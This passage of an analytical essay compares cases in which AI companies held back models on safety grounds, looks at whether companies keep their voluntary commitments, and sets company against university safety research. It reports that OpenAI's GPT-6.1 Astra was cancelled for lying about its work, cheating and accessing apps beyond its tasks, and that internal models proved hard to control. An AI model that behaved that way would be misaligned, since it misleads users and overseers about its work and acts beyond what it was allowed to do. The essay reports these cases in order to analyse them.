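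Cancelling a finished model is expensive, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it rare for a major developer to do so on safety grounds. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because customers do not want an assistant that lies about its work. The model might still have made money for a while, since it was better than its predecessor in some ways, such as giving up less easily on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). But OpenAI had other products to sell. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) counts three new models that September alone, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

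Investors sometimes favor restraint. OpenAI indefinitely shelved a sexually explicit chatbot after employees and investors worried about risks to minors and emotional dependence, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. They may have been as concerned about lawsuits as about children. Both concerns favored shelving the chatbot, because the harm would have been easy to trace to the company.

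### What Moonshot left out

The Chinese company Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement.

By filtering the training data, Moonshot gave up something that some customers, including honest security researchers, would have valued. But on 4 November it published the model's parameters, so anyone can download the model and train it on the missing material. Moonshot cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it. Mythos was also better at hacking than its predecessors, but Anthropic could still switch it off. Moonshot kept its position despite the filter, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models with public parameters on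 one independent index in early December.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts on human intentions, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

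This delay fits the test of restraint better than most of the others, because Anthropic had not found a defect in a product and its rivals had not agreed to wait. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one twentieth of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible, because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects and other companies continued all of theirs. The six weeks may still help Anthropic's security team a great deal.

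Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. One day's price is weak evidence about whether investors punish restraint. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, too short a time to show how much they normally moved. Most existing holders could not yet sell, and a price can swing sharply when few shares are available. Other news also came out that day, including a major cryptography result from Anthropic and a proposal from OpenAI's leaders to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

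Even if the delay did cause the rise, investors may have liked it for several reasons. They may have expected fewer accidents and lawsuits, thought that only a company sure of its lead would wait, or feared a longer delay and been relieved. A better test would compare share prices with the whole market on the days of many such announcements, but there have not been enough announcements.

### The cases compared

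| What the company held back | How long | What it cost | Trigger | Who could check | Whether rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (OpenAI, 2019) | Nearly 9 months | Goodwill among academics | Fear of fake text and spam | A few research partners | Mostly not, and students copied it |
| Meena and LaMDA (Google, 2020–23) | About 3 years | The lead in chatbots, two senior engineers | Safety and reputation | Google, until small public trials in 2022 | No |
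| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | 9 weeks, until a version with filters | Sales to the general public | Hacking ability | More than 40 outside organisations | Yes, OpenAI staged a release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Less than 4 weeks after the announcement | A later launch, some paused work | Hacking ability | Mainly OpenAI | It followed Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | For good, with a successor in November | An October launch | Deception, exceeding its tasks | Mainly OpenAI | No known case |
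| Cyberattack material (Moonshot, 2026) | For good, in this model | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Fear of misuse | Anyone, but only for the finished model | No known case |
| Training of the next Claude (Anthropic, 2026) | At least 6 weeks | A later model | No single incident | METR's staff inside Anthropic | Not by early December |

The longest delay by far came when Google faced no serious competitor. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks, when each company expected the others to release a comparable model soon. Despite fiercer competition, companies held back models more often in 2026 than in earlier years, probably because the models had become much more dangerous. In four of the seven cases, outsiders had to rely mainly on the company's own account of the danger.

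### Models that companies keep for themselves

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had reportedly found in tests that these models, which were far more powerful than the ones they sold, were hard to control. Some insiders thought they could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

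Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but a company would give up only part of a model's benefits, because it could still use the model to write software and design its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A developer that wanted to restrain itself would therefore also have to limit its own use of its models. Anthropic has begun to do this as an experiment, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. The delay is short, but it is the only measure in the table that applies to a company's own use of a finished model.

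### Whether companies keep their commitments

The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023 and 2024, including commitments on outside testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17%. The grades partly measure openness, since a company that did good work in secret would have scored badly, and security is the area where companies have most reason to keep quiet.

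OpenAI and Google have both broken safety promises. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Keeping that promise would have left less computing power for training new products and serving customers. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received anything close to that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year of the promise. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised for major models, then published one weeks later.

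In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for revealing a model's full abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the required sixfold safety margin. It judged that none of this had made its models much riskier. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses when no outsider had forced it to, but it also responded by allowing itself more time for testing and no longer requiring the safety margin.

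Companies seem more likely to keep commitments that require little of them, or that also improve their products, than commitments that take time and computing power away from those products. This pattern is visible in public reporting, and few of the commitments carry any penalty for breaking them.

### Safety research in companies and universities

If commercial funding weakened concern for safety in general, companies would presumably publish less safety research than universities. Strauss and colleagues tested this with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. An AI model helped identify the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When several institutions worked on a paper, the researchers divided the credit among them.

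Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than that of any of the universities. Companies mostly study how to train and test a model before release, while universities do much more of the work on bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses of AI after release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. The table converts their counts for five topics into papers per thousand:

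| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation and spam | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities, and about misinformation only a third as often. This difference follows from Premise 1, because wrong answers drive customers away, while misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. But universities were no more interested than companies in persuasion and flattery, and none of the papers on that topic dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

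The counts are limited because some categories contain fewer than ten company papers and a keyword search misses work that uses other words. Companies may also do research that they never publish. Google DeepMind appears to have been publishing less, partly for competitive reasons.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a belief among AI researchers that the greatest danger is a future model acting on its own. That belief poses a problem for premise 1, which is supposed to be strongest for rare and enormous harms, because companies have published a great deal about preventing those harms. Companies also have a commercial reason to do this research, since the same methods make a model follow instructions better, which customers will pay for.

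Universities also lack the data to study AI in use. Only the companies can see how millions of people use their chatbots and what goes wrong, and those records could be used against the companies in court. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to samples of the records and protecting participating companies from lawsuits. Without such access, academics are free to study harms that companies avoid studying, but they learn about many of them only after a leak or a lawsuit.
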